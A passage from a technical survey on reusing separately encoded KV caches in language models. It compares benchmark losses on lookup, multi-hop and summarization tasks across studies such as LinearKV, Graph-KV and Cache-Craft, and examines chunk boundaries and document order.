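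One study encodes a "single document" as one intact block, while the other splits it into many fragments. The effect is clearest on Qasper, where recovery is 1.00 when the papers stay whole and averages .63 when they are split. The studies also use different models, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

*LinearKV* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed this inconsistency by cutting the contexts for every task into 512-token chunks. It reports no scores for the model without documents, so readers can calculate only the share of the joint score that remains when the caches are reused without recomputing any tokens.

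| Dataset | Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | OLMo-Hybrid-7B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 45% | 60% | 82% |
| NarrativeQA (questions on one long story) | 60% | 39% | 55% |
| HotpotQA | 53% | 54% | 67% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42% | 44% | 62% |
| MuSiQue | 49% | 35% | 42% |
| QMSum | 86% | 97% | 84% |
| GovReport | 60% | 98% | 93% |
| Multi-News | 80% | 99% | 96% |

When all inputs are split the same way, the division between single-document and multi-hop questions mostly disappears. OLMo keeps less of its score on NarrativeQA than on HotpotQA, and Granite keeps less on Qasper than on HotpotQA. Summarization generally holds up much better than question answering. Multi-News scores hold up well on OLMo and Qwen3.6-27B even though these models received its articles in smaller pieces than GPT-OSS-120B did, so the loss on GPT-OSS-120B may be due more to that model than to the task of summarizing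 several documents.

These models are hybrids, which limits comparison with the other studies. Between 75% and 90% of their layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer keeps one fixed-size state that summarizes everything so far, instead of a key and a value for each token. Software can concatenate the keys and values of several chunks, but it has to merge their recurrent states or discard all but one. Some of the loss probably comes from this merging or discarding and would not occur in an ordinary transformer.

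Liu and colleagues also used RULER, a set of artificial tests that vary the task but keep the kind of text and the cuts much the same. Qwen3.6-27B scored as follows on prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Task | Joint | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Find a single planted fact | 1.00 | .99 |
| Find one planted fact among others of the same form | 1.00 | .47 |
| Find all the values planted under one label | 1.00 | .30 |
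| Follow a chain of variable assignments | 1.00 | .10 |
| Name the three most frequent words | 1.00 | .99 |
| Name the ten most frequent words | 1.00 | .08 |

The chain-of-assignments task loses nearly all of its score, as the explanation predicts. The score for finding one fact among similar ones also falls by more than half, even though this task should need no link between blocks, since a single sentence contains both the label and the value. The model seems to have trouble telling similar blocks apart. On Granite, the score for finding a single planted fact fell from 1.00 to .11, so separate encoding can break even simple lookups in a hybrid model.

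The number of chunks matters even when the text and the task stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues went from 8 chunks to 16 in *CacheRepair*, the F1 score with position-aligned caches fell from .231 to .165. Joint encoding doesn't depend on where the cuts fall. Two changes could be responsible for the drop. If the chunks are equal, the share of missing links among document tokens rises from 88% to 94%. The number of separately encoded beginnings in the prompt also doubles, and these would never have appeared in the model's training.

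### Multi-hop losses with no context missing

Cached vectors can also be inexact when no context is missing. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) uses two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 585 examples to examine what happens when a company updates a model and the new version reads caches that the old version wrote. The text before each cached token is unchanged, but the stored vectors don't quite match what the new version would compute.

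| Dataset | New version's own cache | Old version's cache |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in long texts) | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| HotpotQA | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 61.7 | 54.7 |

Of the two multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA loses 3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 6.6) and 2WikiMultihopQA loses 7 (1.5 to 12.7), while the other datasets hardly change. The HotpotQA loss is only just distinguishable from zero. The datasets rank similarly under separate encoding, where 2WikiMultihopQA also does worse than HotpotQA, but missing links between documents cannot have caused the order here.

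One possible reason multi-hop questions lose more is that errors compound. Suppose a disturbance of any kind makes each lookup succeed only 90% of the time, and failures are independent. The model would then answer 90% of one-lookup questions correctly, 81% of two-lookup questions, and 66% of four-lookup questions. Multi-hop questions would therefore lose more even if they had no special need for early integration.

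If a single-document MultiFieldQA question takes one lookup and a HotpotQA question takes two, a model's recovery on HotpotQA should be the square of its recovery on MultiFieldQA. The *KVShareArena* results allow a rough check of this prediction.

| Model | MultiFieldQA, squared | HotpotQA, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .42 | .41 |
| Qwen3-4B | .17 | .32 |
| Qwen3-8B | .16 | .03 |
| Qwen3-14B | .34 | .19 |
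| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .51 | .10 |

Gap recovered is not a probability, and Shi and colleagues cut the two datasets differently, so only large differences mean much here. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, compounding would be enough to explain the whole multi-hop loss. The other three models lose more than compounding would explain, and Qwen3-30B-A3B loses far more.

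## Lookup and summarization

Compounding errors would explain why accuracy drops most on multi-hop questions, but only if single lookups sometimes fail too. It isn't obvious why a lookup would fail when the fact lies entirely within one block, since the model encoded all the relevant words together.

### From the question to the copied answer

Suppose one block contains the sentence "The Kestrel bridge opened in 1931", and someone asks when the bridge opened. A model can answer in four steps.

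1. While the model encodes the block, "1931" attends to "Kestrel bridge" and "opened". From some layer on, its stored key and value describe the year in which this bridge opened.
2. The words of the question attend to one another, and the last token forms a query for the opening year of the Kestrel bridge.
3. At a later layer, this query matches the key of "1931" better than any other key in the prompt, so "1931" gets most of the attention weight.
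4. The attention output is then close to the value of "1931", and the remaining layers turn it into the answer.

Separate encoding preserves the link between the year and the bridge. The weak point is the competition for attention, because the query has to pick one token out of all the blocks. If the right token's score exceeds the score of each of N other tokens by a margin m, the attention formula gives it

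```
weight  =  1 / (1 + N e^(−m))
```

With 8,000 other tokens, a margin of 12 gives the right token 95% of the weight, a margin of 9 gives it 50%, and a margin of 8 gives it 27%. Real scores vary across tokens, but the example shows that slightly inexact keys can make a lookup fail in a long prompt. Similar blocks make this worse because their tokens match the query almost as well. This may be why Qwen3.6-27B found a single planted fact but missed half of those planted among others of the same form.

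Small models can lose most of their accuracy on lookup questions when documents are encoded separately. In their tests of KVLink, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 models questions from NaturalQuestions, each with ten retrieved passages, one of which contained the answer. They placed that passage at each of the ten positions in turn and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with joint encoding and with separate caches with corrected positions.

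| Model | Dataset | Joint | Independent | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | NaturalQuestions (lookup) | 44.6 | 18.6 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 49.3 | 20.5 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NaturalQuestions (lookup) | 69.4 | 24.7 | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 69.3 | 24.6 | 64% |

Both models lose as large a share on lookups as on multi-hop questions, which counts against the explanation that the loss comes from missing connections between passages. Nine of the ten passages were distractors, so information from them was probably not needed to encode the tenth. After Yang and colleagues trained the 3B model on separately encoded text, it answered 62.1% of the NaturalQuestions correctly, even in a version where the passages remained unconnected. Most of the original loss therefore seems to come from difficulty in reading the joined caches.

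Without a no-document score, we can't tell how much of the passages' benefit survived. Larger models may also do better, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the tests by Ikeda and colleagues. But the result means that a loss on multi-hop questions is not by itself evidence of missing integration.

### One cached note

Shi and colleagues tested the simplest case, a prompt with a single cache. One Qwen3-8B agent read the documents and wrote a note, and a second agent answered questions from the note's cache, without the documents. They ran 100 questions from each of their three datasets, one each of scientific-paper, single-document and multi-hop questions.

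When the second agent used the cache unchanged, it did worse on all three datasets than with no documents at all. Position alignment alone brought the scores close to those of full recomputation. Shi and colleagues describe this result in words but give no scores. If the note's cache started at position zero, as the caches in their main tests do, its positions overlapped with those of the new prompt's instructions until alignment shifted them.

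With position alignment, the same model recovered only .03 of the gap on multi-hop questions when it had to join separately encoded articles, far less than with a single cache. But the number of caches is not the only difference. An agent that has read all the documents can combine the relevant facts in its note, perhaps in a single sentence, so the second agent may only have to look up the answer to what would otherwise be a multi-hop question.

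A related experiment by Shi and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Several agents each read a different part of the HotpotQA material and wrote a report without seeing the question, and a final agent answered from the reports' caches. When the material was split among more agents, position alignment recovered a smaller share of the gap. With the material split among all the agents, it left .76 of the gap unrecovered for Qwen3-8B (95% interval .46 to 1.19). Adding agents increased the number of separate caches but also scattered the facts over more reports, and either change could explain the result.

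### When the meaning lies in another block

Some lookups do need text from another block, as the Halden Marine question did. The invented examples below cover four common cases.

| What the block lacks | Text in the block | Text in an earlier block | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who a pronoun refers to | "She resigned in May." | "Ines Holt, the finance director" | When did Ines Holt resign? |
| What an abbreviation means | "The RTO is two hours." | "recovery time objective (RTO)" | What is the recovery time objective? |
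| The header of a table | "Leeds, 14, 9" | "Site, staff, vacancies" | How many vacancies does Leeds have? |
| A section title | "Notice is two weeks." | "Contractors" | How much notice must a contractor give? |

The section title is the easiest to lose, because a system that cuts text at a fixed length will sometimes cut directly below a heading. Take a staff handbook divided like this:

```
block 4:   ... Overtime needs written approval.
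           7.2 Contractors

block 5:   Notice is two weeks. Return all equipment
           on the last day.
           7.3 Permanent staff

block 6:   Notice is three months. ...
```

Under joint encoding, the tokens in "two weeks" attend to the heading just above them, so their stored vectors can represent a contractor's notice period. A question about contractors matches those vectors directly.

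Under independent encoding, "two weeks" and "three months" each describe only a notice period. The word "contractor" in the question matches only the heading at the end of block 4. Because alignment places block 5 directly after block 4, the model can still find the heading and then look for a notice period in the text that follows. This takes two lookups, where joint encoding needed one. Without position alignment, blocks 5 and 6 would start at the same position, so the model couldn't use position to tell which one follows the heading.

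The cut also puts the heading "Permanent staff" in the same block as "two weeks", the contractors' notice period. Because the heading comes after "two weeks", its vectors can take in that figure. The correct "three months" is in a different block with no heading. A model asked about permanent staff could therefore give the wrong answer, even though the handbook is clear.

Repeating headings and table headers at the start of each block would fix this while adding a few tokens. Pronouns and abbreviations are harder to fix, because someone has to rewrite the text or choose blocks large enough to include the text that explains them.

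### What careless cuts cost

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, measured how much the choice of boundaries matters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide more than 30,000 texts, including books, code, web pages and conversations, into self-contained pieces. They then trained a segmenter, a small language model that predicts where to divide a text.

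The paper compares the segmenter with simpler rules on LongBench, using Qwen3-8B without training on separate blocks. It reports that every rule produced the same number of blocks. The last column covers tasks whose prompts contain worked examples.

| Where the cuts fall | Single-document questions | Multi-document questions | Summaries | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts (joint encoding) | 47.5 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
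| Chosen by the segmenter | 36.9 | 17.9 | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Random line breaks | 35.3 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| Random spaces between words | 36.8 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 10.5 |
| Ends of sentences | 11.6 | 6.1 | 21.6 | 8.7 |

Cutting documents at the ends of sentences lowers the score on single-document questions by three quarters. Cutting at random spaces, which often fall in the middle of a sentence, does as well on these questions as using the segmenter's cuts. If broken references caused most of the loss, cuts within sentences should do more harm than cuts between them. Li and colleagues read their results as evidence that segmentation matters, but they don't explain the drop at sentence ends. Until someone does, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of broken references.

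Learning from examples gives better evidence. Cutting the text at line breaks scores more than twice as high as cutting it at random spaces. This makes sense if a cut within a line separates a worked example's question from its answer, so that neither piece is a complete example.

Careful boundaries also help a little on single-document questions once a model has been trained on separate blocks. Li and colleagues tested such a model, based on Tulu 3. It scored 42.9 when the segmenter placed the boundaries, 40.5 when they fell at random spaces and 13.3 when they fell at sentence ends. The original model scored 45.0 with joint encoding.

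Li and colleagues found another failure that none of the boundary rules they tested prevented. LongBench includes an artificial task in which the model reads numbered paragraphs and an abstract, then has to give the number of the paragraph that the abstract summarizes. On the task group that includes it, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 with joint encoding, 3.7 with the segmenter's boundaries, and at most 8.7 with any other rule. In their example, each block contains a paragraph together with its number, so the model does not need to link the two across blocks.

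They call this "lost in block head", because the number is at the very start of the block, where earlier work had found highly abnormal attention patterns. After training with four special marker tokens at the start of each block, the model scored 67.0 again, and its single-document score rose to 46.4. Leaving out the markers lowered a smaller model's score on the artificial tasks from 66.3 to 52.3 (Qwen3-4B). Here at least, unfamiliar caches explain the failure much better than missing context does.

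### Predicting which blocks depend on earlier text

*Cache-Craft* turns its comparison of attention between and within chunks into a score for how much each chunk relies on earlier text. For a chunk C_i, it calculates two averages over all layers:

```
a  =  Σ (earlier chunks C_j)  [attention from C_i to C_j] / (|C_i| · |C_j|)

b  =  [attention from C_i to its own earlier tokens] / |C_i|²

Cache Context Impact  =  1 / (1 + e^(−a/b))
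```

Here |C_i| is the number of tokens in the chunk, so a and b measure attention per pair of tokens. The paper gives the score a range from 0 to 1, but the score can't fall below 0.5 because a/b is never negative. A chunk whose a is a quarter of its b scores 0.56 and depends mainly on itself, while one whose a is twice its b scores 0.88 and depends heavily on earlier text.

*Cache-Craft* distinguishes three cases. If a chunk attends mostly to itself, its stored cache can be reused unchanged in a new prompt. If attention to an earlier chunk dominates throughout, the stored cache is useless without that earlier chunk. If only a few tokens attend strongly to earlier text, the system can recompute those tokens and reuse the rest. In the paper's measurements, a small subset of tokens accounts for most of a chunk's score.

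*Cache-Craft* saves its chunk caches from earlier requests, so unlike independently encoded blocks, each one contains context from the documents that preceded it. The system therefore also checks how much of that context is present in the new prompt. Suppose a chunk has a score of .88, and 80% of its attention to earlier documents went to one document and 20% to another. If only the first document is in the new prompt, the share of tokens to recompute is .88 × (1 − .8), or about 18%, ignoring a scaling factor and a penalty for changed order.

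Reusing chunks encoded in the wrong context can make answers much worse. When the five chunks in a prompt each came from a different past request, F1 fell by 50%, even though the system had updated their positions. Systems can rarely avoid mixing requests, since all five chunks came from a single past request in only about 10% of cases in a commercial system and 8% in 2WikiMQA.

The score has two limitations as a guide to lookup failures. First, it averages over all pairs of tokens, so one decisive link, such as the one from "She" to "Ines Holt", hardly changes it in a chunk of several hundred tokens. Choosing individual tokens to recompute solves this problem only if those tokens attend strongly to the right place. Second, a is always zero for a block encoded alone, so someone has to encode the block jointly at least once to find out what it is missing.

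### Picking out points and merging accounts

Summarization mostly keeps its scores when a model encodes documents separately, even though it seems to need every part of every document. This is partly because writing a summary involves two different jobs, as two invented news reports show.

```
morning:   Council leaders expect to approve the plan to
           close Norwood library tonight.

evening:   Councillors rejected the closure of Norwood
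           library after residents objected.
```

The model first picks out the main points, which it can do block by block because each report's point is clear without the other. It then has to merge them, which it can't do from one report at a time. The summary should say that the council rejected the plan, because the evening report supersedes the morning one. Repeated facts also need merging, so if six articles give the same number of injuries, the summary should give it once and not add the numbers up.

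The model can still merge documents while writing, however. After it has written "The council", it can attend to both "expect to approve" and "rejected" and choose between them. As with written reasoning, a longer output gives the model more chances to combine documents.

This distinction may explain why GPT-OSS-120B's performance held up on summaries of single reports and meetings but fell on Multi-News, the only one of these tasks that required it to reconcile separately encoded articles as it wrote. However, two of the three models in *LinearKV* kept nearly all of their Multi-News scores, which suggests that joint encoding is not generally necessary.

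Other results bear on merging less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues report these ROUGE-L scores for separate caches with corrected positions and no training:

| Dataset | 1B, joint | 1B, independent | 3B, joint | 3B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | .197 | .179 | .200 | .203 |
| SAMSum (short chat dialogues) | .301 | .199 | .328 | .224 |

The Multi-News scores barely change, but Yang and colleagues separated the worked examples in the prompt, not the articles to be summarized, so the test provides little evidence about merging information across articles. SAMSum is more informative because both models lose about a third of their score even though each example is complete in its own block. A worked example mainly shows the model what kind of summary to write, and the model has no obvious need for facts from one example to understand another. After training on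 separately encoded text, the 3B model recovered to .316, again with nothing connecting the blocks.

Yang and colleagues trained their models to summarize articles cut into 100-token segments, each encoded separately. They report no test scores on articles cut this way. Leaving the summarization data out of the 1B model's training lowered its SAMSum score only from .256 to .250.

*CacheBlend* tested three larger models, Mistral-7B, Yi-34B and Llama-70B, on 60 cases from Multi-News and 200 from SAMSum. With its repair, ROUGE-L scores were .03 to .25 higher than with plain reuse and within .02 of joint encoding. Plain reuse must therefore have lowered the score by up to about .25 for some combination of model and dataset. That loss is larger than the Llama models' entire Multi-News scores above, so it probably occurred on SAMSum. The repair's benefit also seems to depend on the model. When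 Yang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B, the SAMSum score fell from .224 to .146.

Summarization losses can be large, at least in prompts that teach by example. When the task is simply to summarize a text, though, the scores in Li and colleagues' table are stable. Even cutting the text at sentence ends left Qwen3-8B with a quarter of its score on single-document questions but 90% of its score on summaries. It would be odd for a model that could hardly find a fact in a document to summarize it almost perfectly.

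### A good score for a false summary

ROUGE-L may be hiding part of the damage. The score combines two fractions: the share of the summary that belongs to the longest word sequence it has in common with the reference, and the share of the reference that does. Here is how it judges two summaries of the library story:

| | Text | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The council rejected the plan to close the Norwood library after residents objected. | | |
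| False summary | The council approved the plan to close the Norwood library after residents objected. | 12 of 13 | .92 |
| True summary | Norwood library will stay open: councillors turned down its closure following local protests. | 2 of 13 | .15 |

The false summary scores six times as high as the true one, although it says the opposite of what happened. ROUGE-L counts "approved" as one wrong word among thirteen. Real summaries are longer and rarely this close to the reference, but a model can still get much of the available score by using the right names and phrases in roughly the right order, even if it attaches them to the wrong events.

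ROUGE-L does detect whether a model has seen the source, since GPT-OSS-120B scored only .03 to .07 without documents. It is much less sensitive to whether the model has understood how the parts of the source relate, which is the understanding that separate encoding puts at risk.

A factual-consistency measure would compare the summary with the source documents instead of a reference summary. A person or another model splits the summary into individual claims and checks whether the documents support each one. The false summary contains three claims. The documents support two (the plan would close the library, and residents objected) and contradict the third (the council approved it), so it scores two thirds. The true summary gets a full score despite its different wording.

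Such a measure would need to be paired with a measure of coverage, since the summary "The council discussed a library" contradicts nothing but leaves out the news. The checker would also have to encode the documents jointly, or it could make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. Yang and colleagues and *CacheBlend* both score their summaries with ROUGE-L alone.

Checking individual claims would also help distinguish the two explanations. If missing integration causes the errors, they should mostly appear in claims that combine several articles, such as which report supersedes another. If the model instead has trouble reading the joined caches, errors should also appear in claims drawn from a single article.

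## Questions that chain facts across documents

Multi-hop questions show what separate encoding breaks more clearly than summaries do, because each question has a short answer and a known set of supporting documents. But "multi-hop" covers several kinds of question, and a lack of integration across documents should harm only some of them.

### What the three benchmarks ask

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some are bridge questions, and others are comparison questions about two things of the same kind, such as two basketball players. The usual test mixes the two supporting paragraphs with eight distractors, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it.

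Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) from templates and a database of facts. Besides comparison questions, 2Wiki has three types that involve a bridge. Compositional questions spell out both steps of the chain. Inference questions imply both steps with one word, such as "grandchild". Bridge-comparison questions require following a separate chain for each of two things and then comparing the results.

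MuSiQue combines single-fact questions into longer ones with two to four hops. *BeamAggR* (2024) lists six structures for these questions. Some are straight chains, and in others two bridges lead into one final question. MuSiQue labels its questions by number of hops rather than by type, so *HopWeaver* (2025) uses MuSiQue's two-hop questions as a stand-in for bridge questions.

| Benchmark | Type | Example | Loss if missing integration is the cause |
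|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Bridge | When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? | Clear |
| HotpotQA | Comparison | Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant? | Small |
| 2Wiki | Compositional | Why did the founder of Versus die? | Clear |
| 2Wiki | Inference | Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah? | Clear |
| 2Wiki | Comparison | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? | Small |
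| 2Wiki | Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | Clear, since it needs two chains |
| MuSiQue | Chain of two to four hops | Which river runs through the birthplace of the director of The Salt Road? (invented) | Clear, growing with the number of hops |

However, many bridge questions can be answered without combining facts from two documents. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) classified only 27% of 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA as requiring multi-hop reasoning. People who saw only one of the two supporting paragraphs scored 82 F1, against 87 with both. For example, a question that asks for a Portuguese director's birthplace is easy to answer if only one paragraph mentions a Portuguese director.

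2Wiki has fewer such shortcuts. For its chained questions, Ho and colleagues required the first paragraph to mention the bridge but not the answer, and a model that can only reason over single paragraphs scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2Wiki than on HotpotQA. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-120B, which lost almost three times as many points on 2Wiki as on HotpotQA. The MuSiQue results fit less well, because the model lost no more points there than on 2Wiki, even though MuSiQue consists entirely of chained questions and about a third of the questions in the full 2Wiki dataset are plain comparisons.

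### Losses by type of question

At least two studies report the losses separately for each question type. In *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022) gave two models the ten HotpotQA paragraphs in one sequence or in five separately encoded windows of two paragraphs each. The windows all occupied the same positions, just before the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

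| Question type | Model size | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 7.5B | 15.3 | 21.5 |
| Comparison | 17B | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| Bridge | 7.5B | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Bridge | 17B | 27.1 | 24.0 |

Scores fell 3 to 5 points on bridge questions and rose 6 to 8 on comparison questions. Ratner and colleagues argue that a model can answer a comparison question by extracting each basketball player's number of teams independently, but that for a bridge question it must already know that Thom Yorke is Radiohead's singer when it reads about his birth. This is an early form of the explanation being tested. It doesn't account for the gain on comparison questions, since removing links between documents can't add information. Perhaps having every window equally close to the question helped.

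Wang and colleagues, who developed Graph-KV, give a broader breakdown. They tested a conventionally trained Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained further to handle separate blocks, with ten passages per question. For separate caches, the conventional model used the shared positions of Ratner and colleagues. Each loss below is the published joint score minus the published separate score, in percentage points.

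| Question type | Conventional model, joint score | Loss | Adapted model, joint score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact (TriviaQA) | 76.2 | 16.1 | 76.6 | 2.2 |
| Single story (NarrativeQA) | 60.6 | 21.4 | 63.2 | 3.8 |
| Comparison (HotpotQA) | 74.4 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 1.7 |
| Comparison (2Wiki) | 86.8 | 16.7 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| Bridge (HotpotQA) | 73.2 | 39.9 | 78.8 | 7.2 |
| Compositional (2Wiki) | 67.2 | 34.6 | 70.8 | 9.9 |
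| Inference (2Wiki) | 24.7 | 10.6 | 63.1 | 12.7 |
| Bridge-comparison (2Wiki) | 74.6 | 7.5 | 90.1 | 0.2 |

The conventional model loses heavily on almost every type of question, including those that need no link between passages. The adapted model loses little on single facts and comparisons but still loses 7 to 13 points on three of the four chained types. This is some of the best evidence that the lack of integration between passages matters, because the loss that remains after adaptation is mostly on questions that require linking them.

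Compounding errors could account for part of the loss on questions that chain facts. The adapted model loses 3% to 6% of its joint score on TriviaQA and NarrativeQA, so two lookups in a row might lose 6% to 12%. The 9% loss on HotpotQA's bridge questions is within that range, but the losses on compositional questions (14%) and inference questions (20%) are larger.

Bridge-comparison questions are a problem for the explanation. They need two chains, yet the adapted model loses almost nothing on them, and even the conventional model loses less than on any other type. (The paper labels their column "bridge", which appears to mean bridge-comparison because the other three 2Wiki types have their own columns.) The scoring may hide some of the damage. Wang and colleagues accept an answer if the correct name appears anywhere in it, so a model that mentions both films in a comparison gets credit whichever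 it chooses. When a question offers two options, a model that fails to find the facts also has an even chance of guessing correctly. Both problems affect plain comparison questions too, so their small losses are weaker evidence than they look.

The adapted model had also trained on examples from 2Wiki, but not from HotpotQA. It may have learned shortcuts from 2Wiki's templates, particularly for bridge-comparison questions.

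### Losses by number of hops

If the question tokens have to resolve the hops one after another, encoding documents separately should reduce accuracy more on longer chains. Wang and colleagues tested the adapted model on MorehopQA, whose questions are labeled as having one to five hops.

| Hops | Questions | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 444 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 416 | 20.4 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 154 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
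| 4 | 13 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 91 | 30.8 | 27.5 |

The loss doesn't grow with the number of hops. Separate encoding does better at two hops, and the apparent sharp drop at four hops comes from a single question. At five hops, the difference is three questions. But the joint scores don't fall steadily with more hops either, so the hop labels may be a poor measure of how many links between passages an answer needs. MuSiQue would be a better test, but neither of these studies reports MuSiQue losses by number of hops.

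### Letting the passages read each other again

Graph-KV restores some of the missing links and shows how much accuracy comes back. It works in three steps:

1. The model encodes all ten passages separately.
2. The system takes the three passages most similar to the question as sources. The model then encodes each of the other seven again, this time with access to the sources' caches.
3. The question attends to the sources and to the seven updated passages.

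Joint encoding links 45 pairs of passages, since each passage can attend to all earlier ones. Graph-KV with three sources links only 21, but these suit bridge questions well. A question about the director of The Salt Road resembles the article on the film, so that article is likely to be chosen as a source. The article on Ana Ferreira can then attend to the film credit, as it could under joint encoding if the film's article came first.

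In a fuller version, every passage is a source for every other passage, giving 90 ordered pairs. The table shows the percentage of questions the adapted model answered correctly.

| Questions | Separate | Graph-KV, three sources | Graph-KV, all pairs | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (HotpotQA) | 71.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Compositional (2Wiki) | 60.9 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Inference (2Wiki) | 50.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
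| NarrativeQA | 59.4 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| MorehopQA | 37.9 | 38.1 | 44.9 | 37.4 |

With three sources, Graph-KV recovers 70% of the loss on compositional questions, 64% on bridge questions and half on inference questions. Linking all pairs works better than using three sources on HotpotQA but slightly worse on 2Wiki.

The passages may have needed each other's information. But Graph-KV also recovers more than half of the small losses on TriviaQA and three quarters of those on NarrativeQA, where Wang and colleagues say a model can often answer from one passage. Encoding a passage again after any other text may help by making its cache more like the caches the model normally uses. If accuracy still rose when the seven passages were encoded after three unrelated sources, the links between passages couldn't be the reason.

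On MorehopQA, the all-pairs version scores 7.5 points above joint encoding, so it must do more than restore what separate encoding removed. Each passage's encoding can now draw on later passages as well as earlier ones. The question's tokens also attend to each passage twice, in its original and updated encodings. Repetition alone can help a lot. In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024), repeating the documents under joint encoding raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on 2Wiki's compositional questions from 38.1 to 48.2, and on bridge-comparison questions from 34.9 to 65.1.

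Links between documents matter more visibly in ARXIV-QA, a test that Wang and colleagues built from 60 scientific papers and the papers they cite. To answer each question, the model must understand a method in the main paper and find the matching detail in a reference. When the prompt contained only the relevant papers, joint encoding did well, while all three separate-encoding methods answered far fewer questions correctly. Graph-KV, which let the main paper attend to its references, performed about as well as joint encoding at its best. The test has only 60 questions, and each prompt is about 88,000 tokens long, so missing links may not be the only difficulty.

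A system can also add the links as text. *IndexRAG* (2026) describes one that writes "bridging facts" from several documents into the index before any question arrives. These facts raised scores by 5.7 points on 2Wiki's compositional questions and 3.7 on inference questions, but only 1.4 on comparisons and 0.2 on bridge-comparisons. This pattern is close to that of the adapted Llama's losses. The bridge-comparison gain is small because each bridging fact tends to cover only one of the question's two chains. Bridging facts can also help the search component find the right passages, so the gains may not come entirely from how the model reads them.

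### Keeping only the supporting documents

Ikeda and colleagues tried to find out how much of GPT-OSS-120B's loss came from the distractors. They gave the model each question, its reference answer and all the candidate documents, and had it select the relevant ones. They then repeated the test with only the selected documents, usually two or a few more.

| Dataset | All documents: joint | Separate | Loss | Selected documents: joint | Separate | Loss |
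|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | .71 | .60 | .11 | .71 | .67 | .04 |
| 2Wiki | .80 | .50 | .30 | .78 | .57 | .21 |
| MuSiQue | .61 | .40 | .21 | .60 | .47 | .13 |

Removing the distractors hardly changes the score with joint encoding, but raises the score with separate encoding by .07 on all three datasets. This eliminates almost two thirds of the loss from separate encoding on HotpotQA, a little over a third on MuSiQue, and less than a third on 2Wiki.

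The supporting documents are encoded separately in both tests, so the improvement can't come from restored links between them. But missing links may still have caused this part of the loss, because removing distractors can make a link unnecessary. Suppose the full prompt contains the birthplaces of four directors. The model has to work out that Ana Ferreira directed The Salt Road before it can choose Porto. If only the articles on the film and on Ferreira remain, Porto is the only birthplace in the prompt, and the model can find it without knowing who made the film.

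The test also removes passages that compete for the question's attention and, at the same time, reduces the number of separately encoded blocks. Going from ten blocks to two, for example, leaves two separately encoded beginnings instead of ten. Ikeda and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to either change.

The selection used the reference answer, so the result can't show what a real retrieval system would achieve. A model given the answer "Porto" can keep the one article that mentions Porto, while a retrieval system has to find that article from the question.

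A more direct test would keep all ten documents but encode the two supporting ones together, restoring the link that a bridge question needs. Ratner and colleagues don't report separate results for the questions where this happened by chance, which would be about one in nine if the paragraphs were in random order.

### Does the order of the documents matter?

If models rely on information that a document's encoding includes from earlier documents, accuracy under joint encoding should depend on the order of the documents. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (ACL 2025) tests this on 2,417 MuSiQue questions with up to 20 documents each. In the forward arrangement, the supporting documents follow the order of reasoning, so the document about the film would come before the one about its director. The backward arrangement reverses them.

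The study also includes models fine-tuned on MuSiQue. Some of these use two-way attention, which lets each document token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the study's eight ordinary language models.

| Model and condition | Backward | Forward | Advantage of forward order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, immediate answer | 26.8 | 29.3 | 2.5 |
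| Qwen2.5-7B, written reasoning | 34.2 | 38.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 55.7 | 59.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with two-way attention | 61.5 | 63.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate answer | 36.9 | 35.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning | 44.0 | 44.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 61.4 | 64.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with two-way attention | 64.3 | 66.9 | 2.6 |

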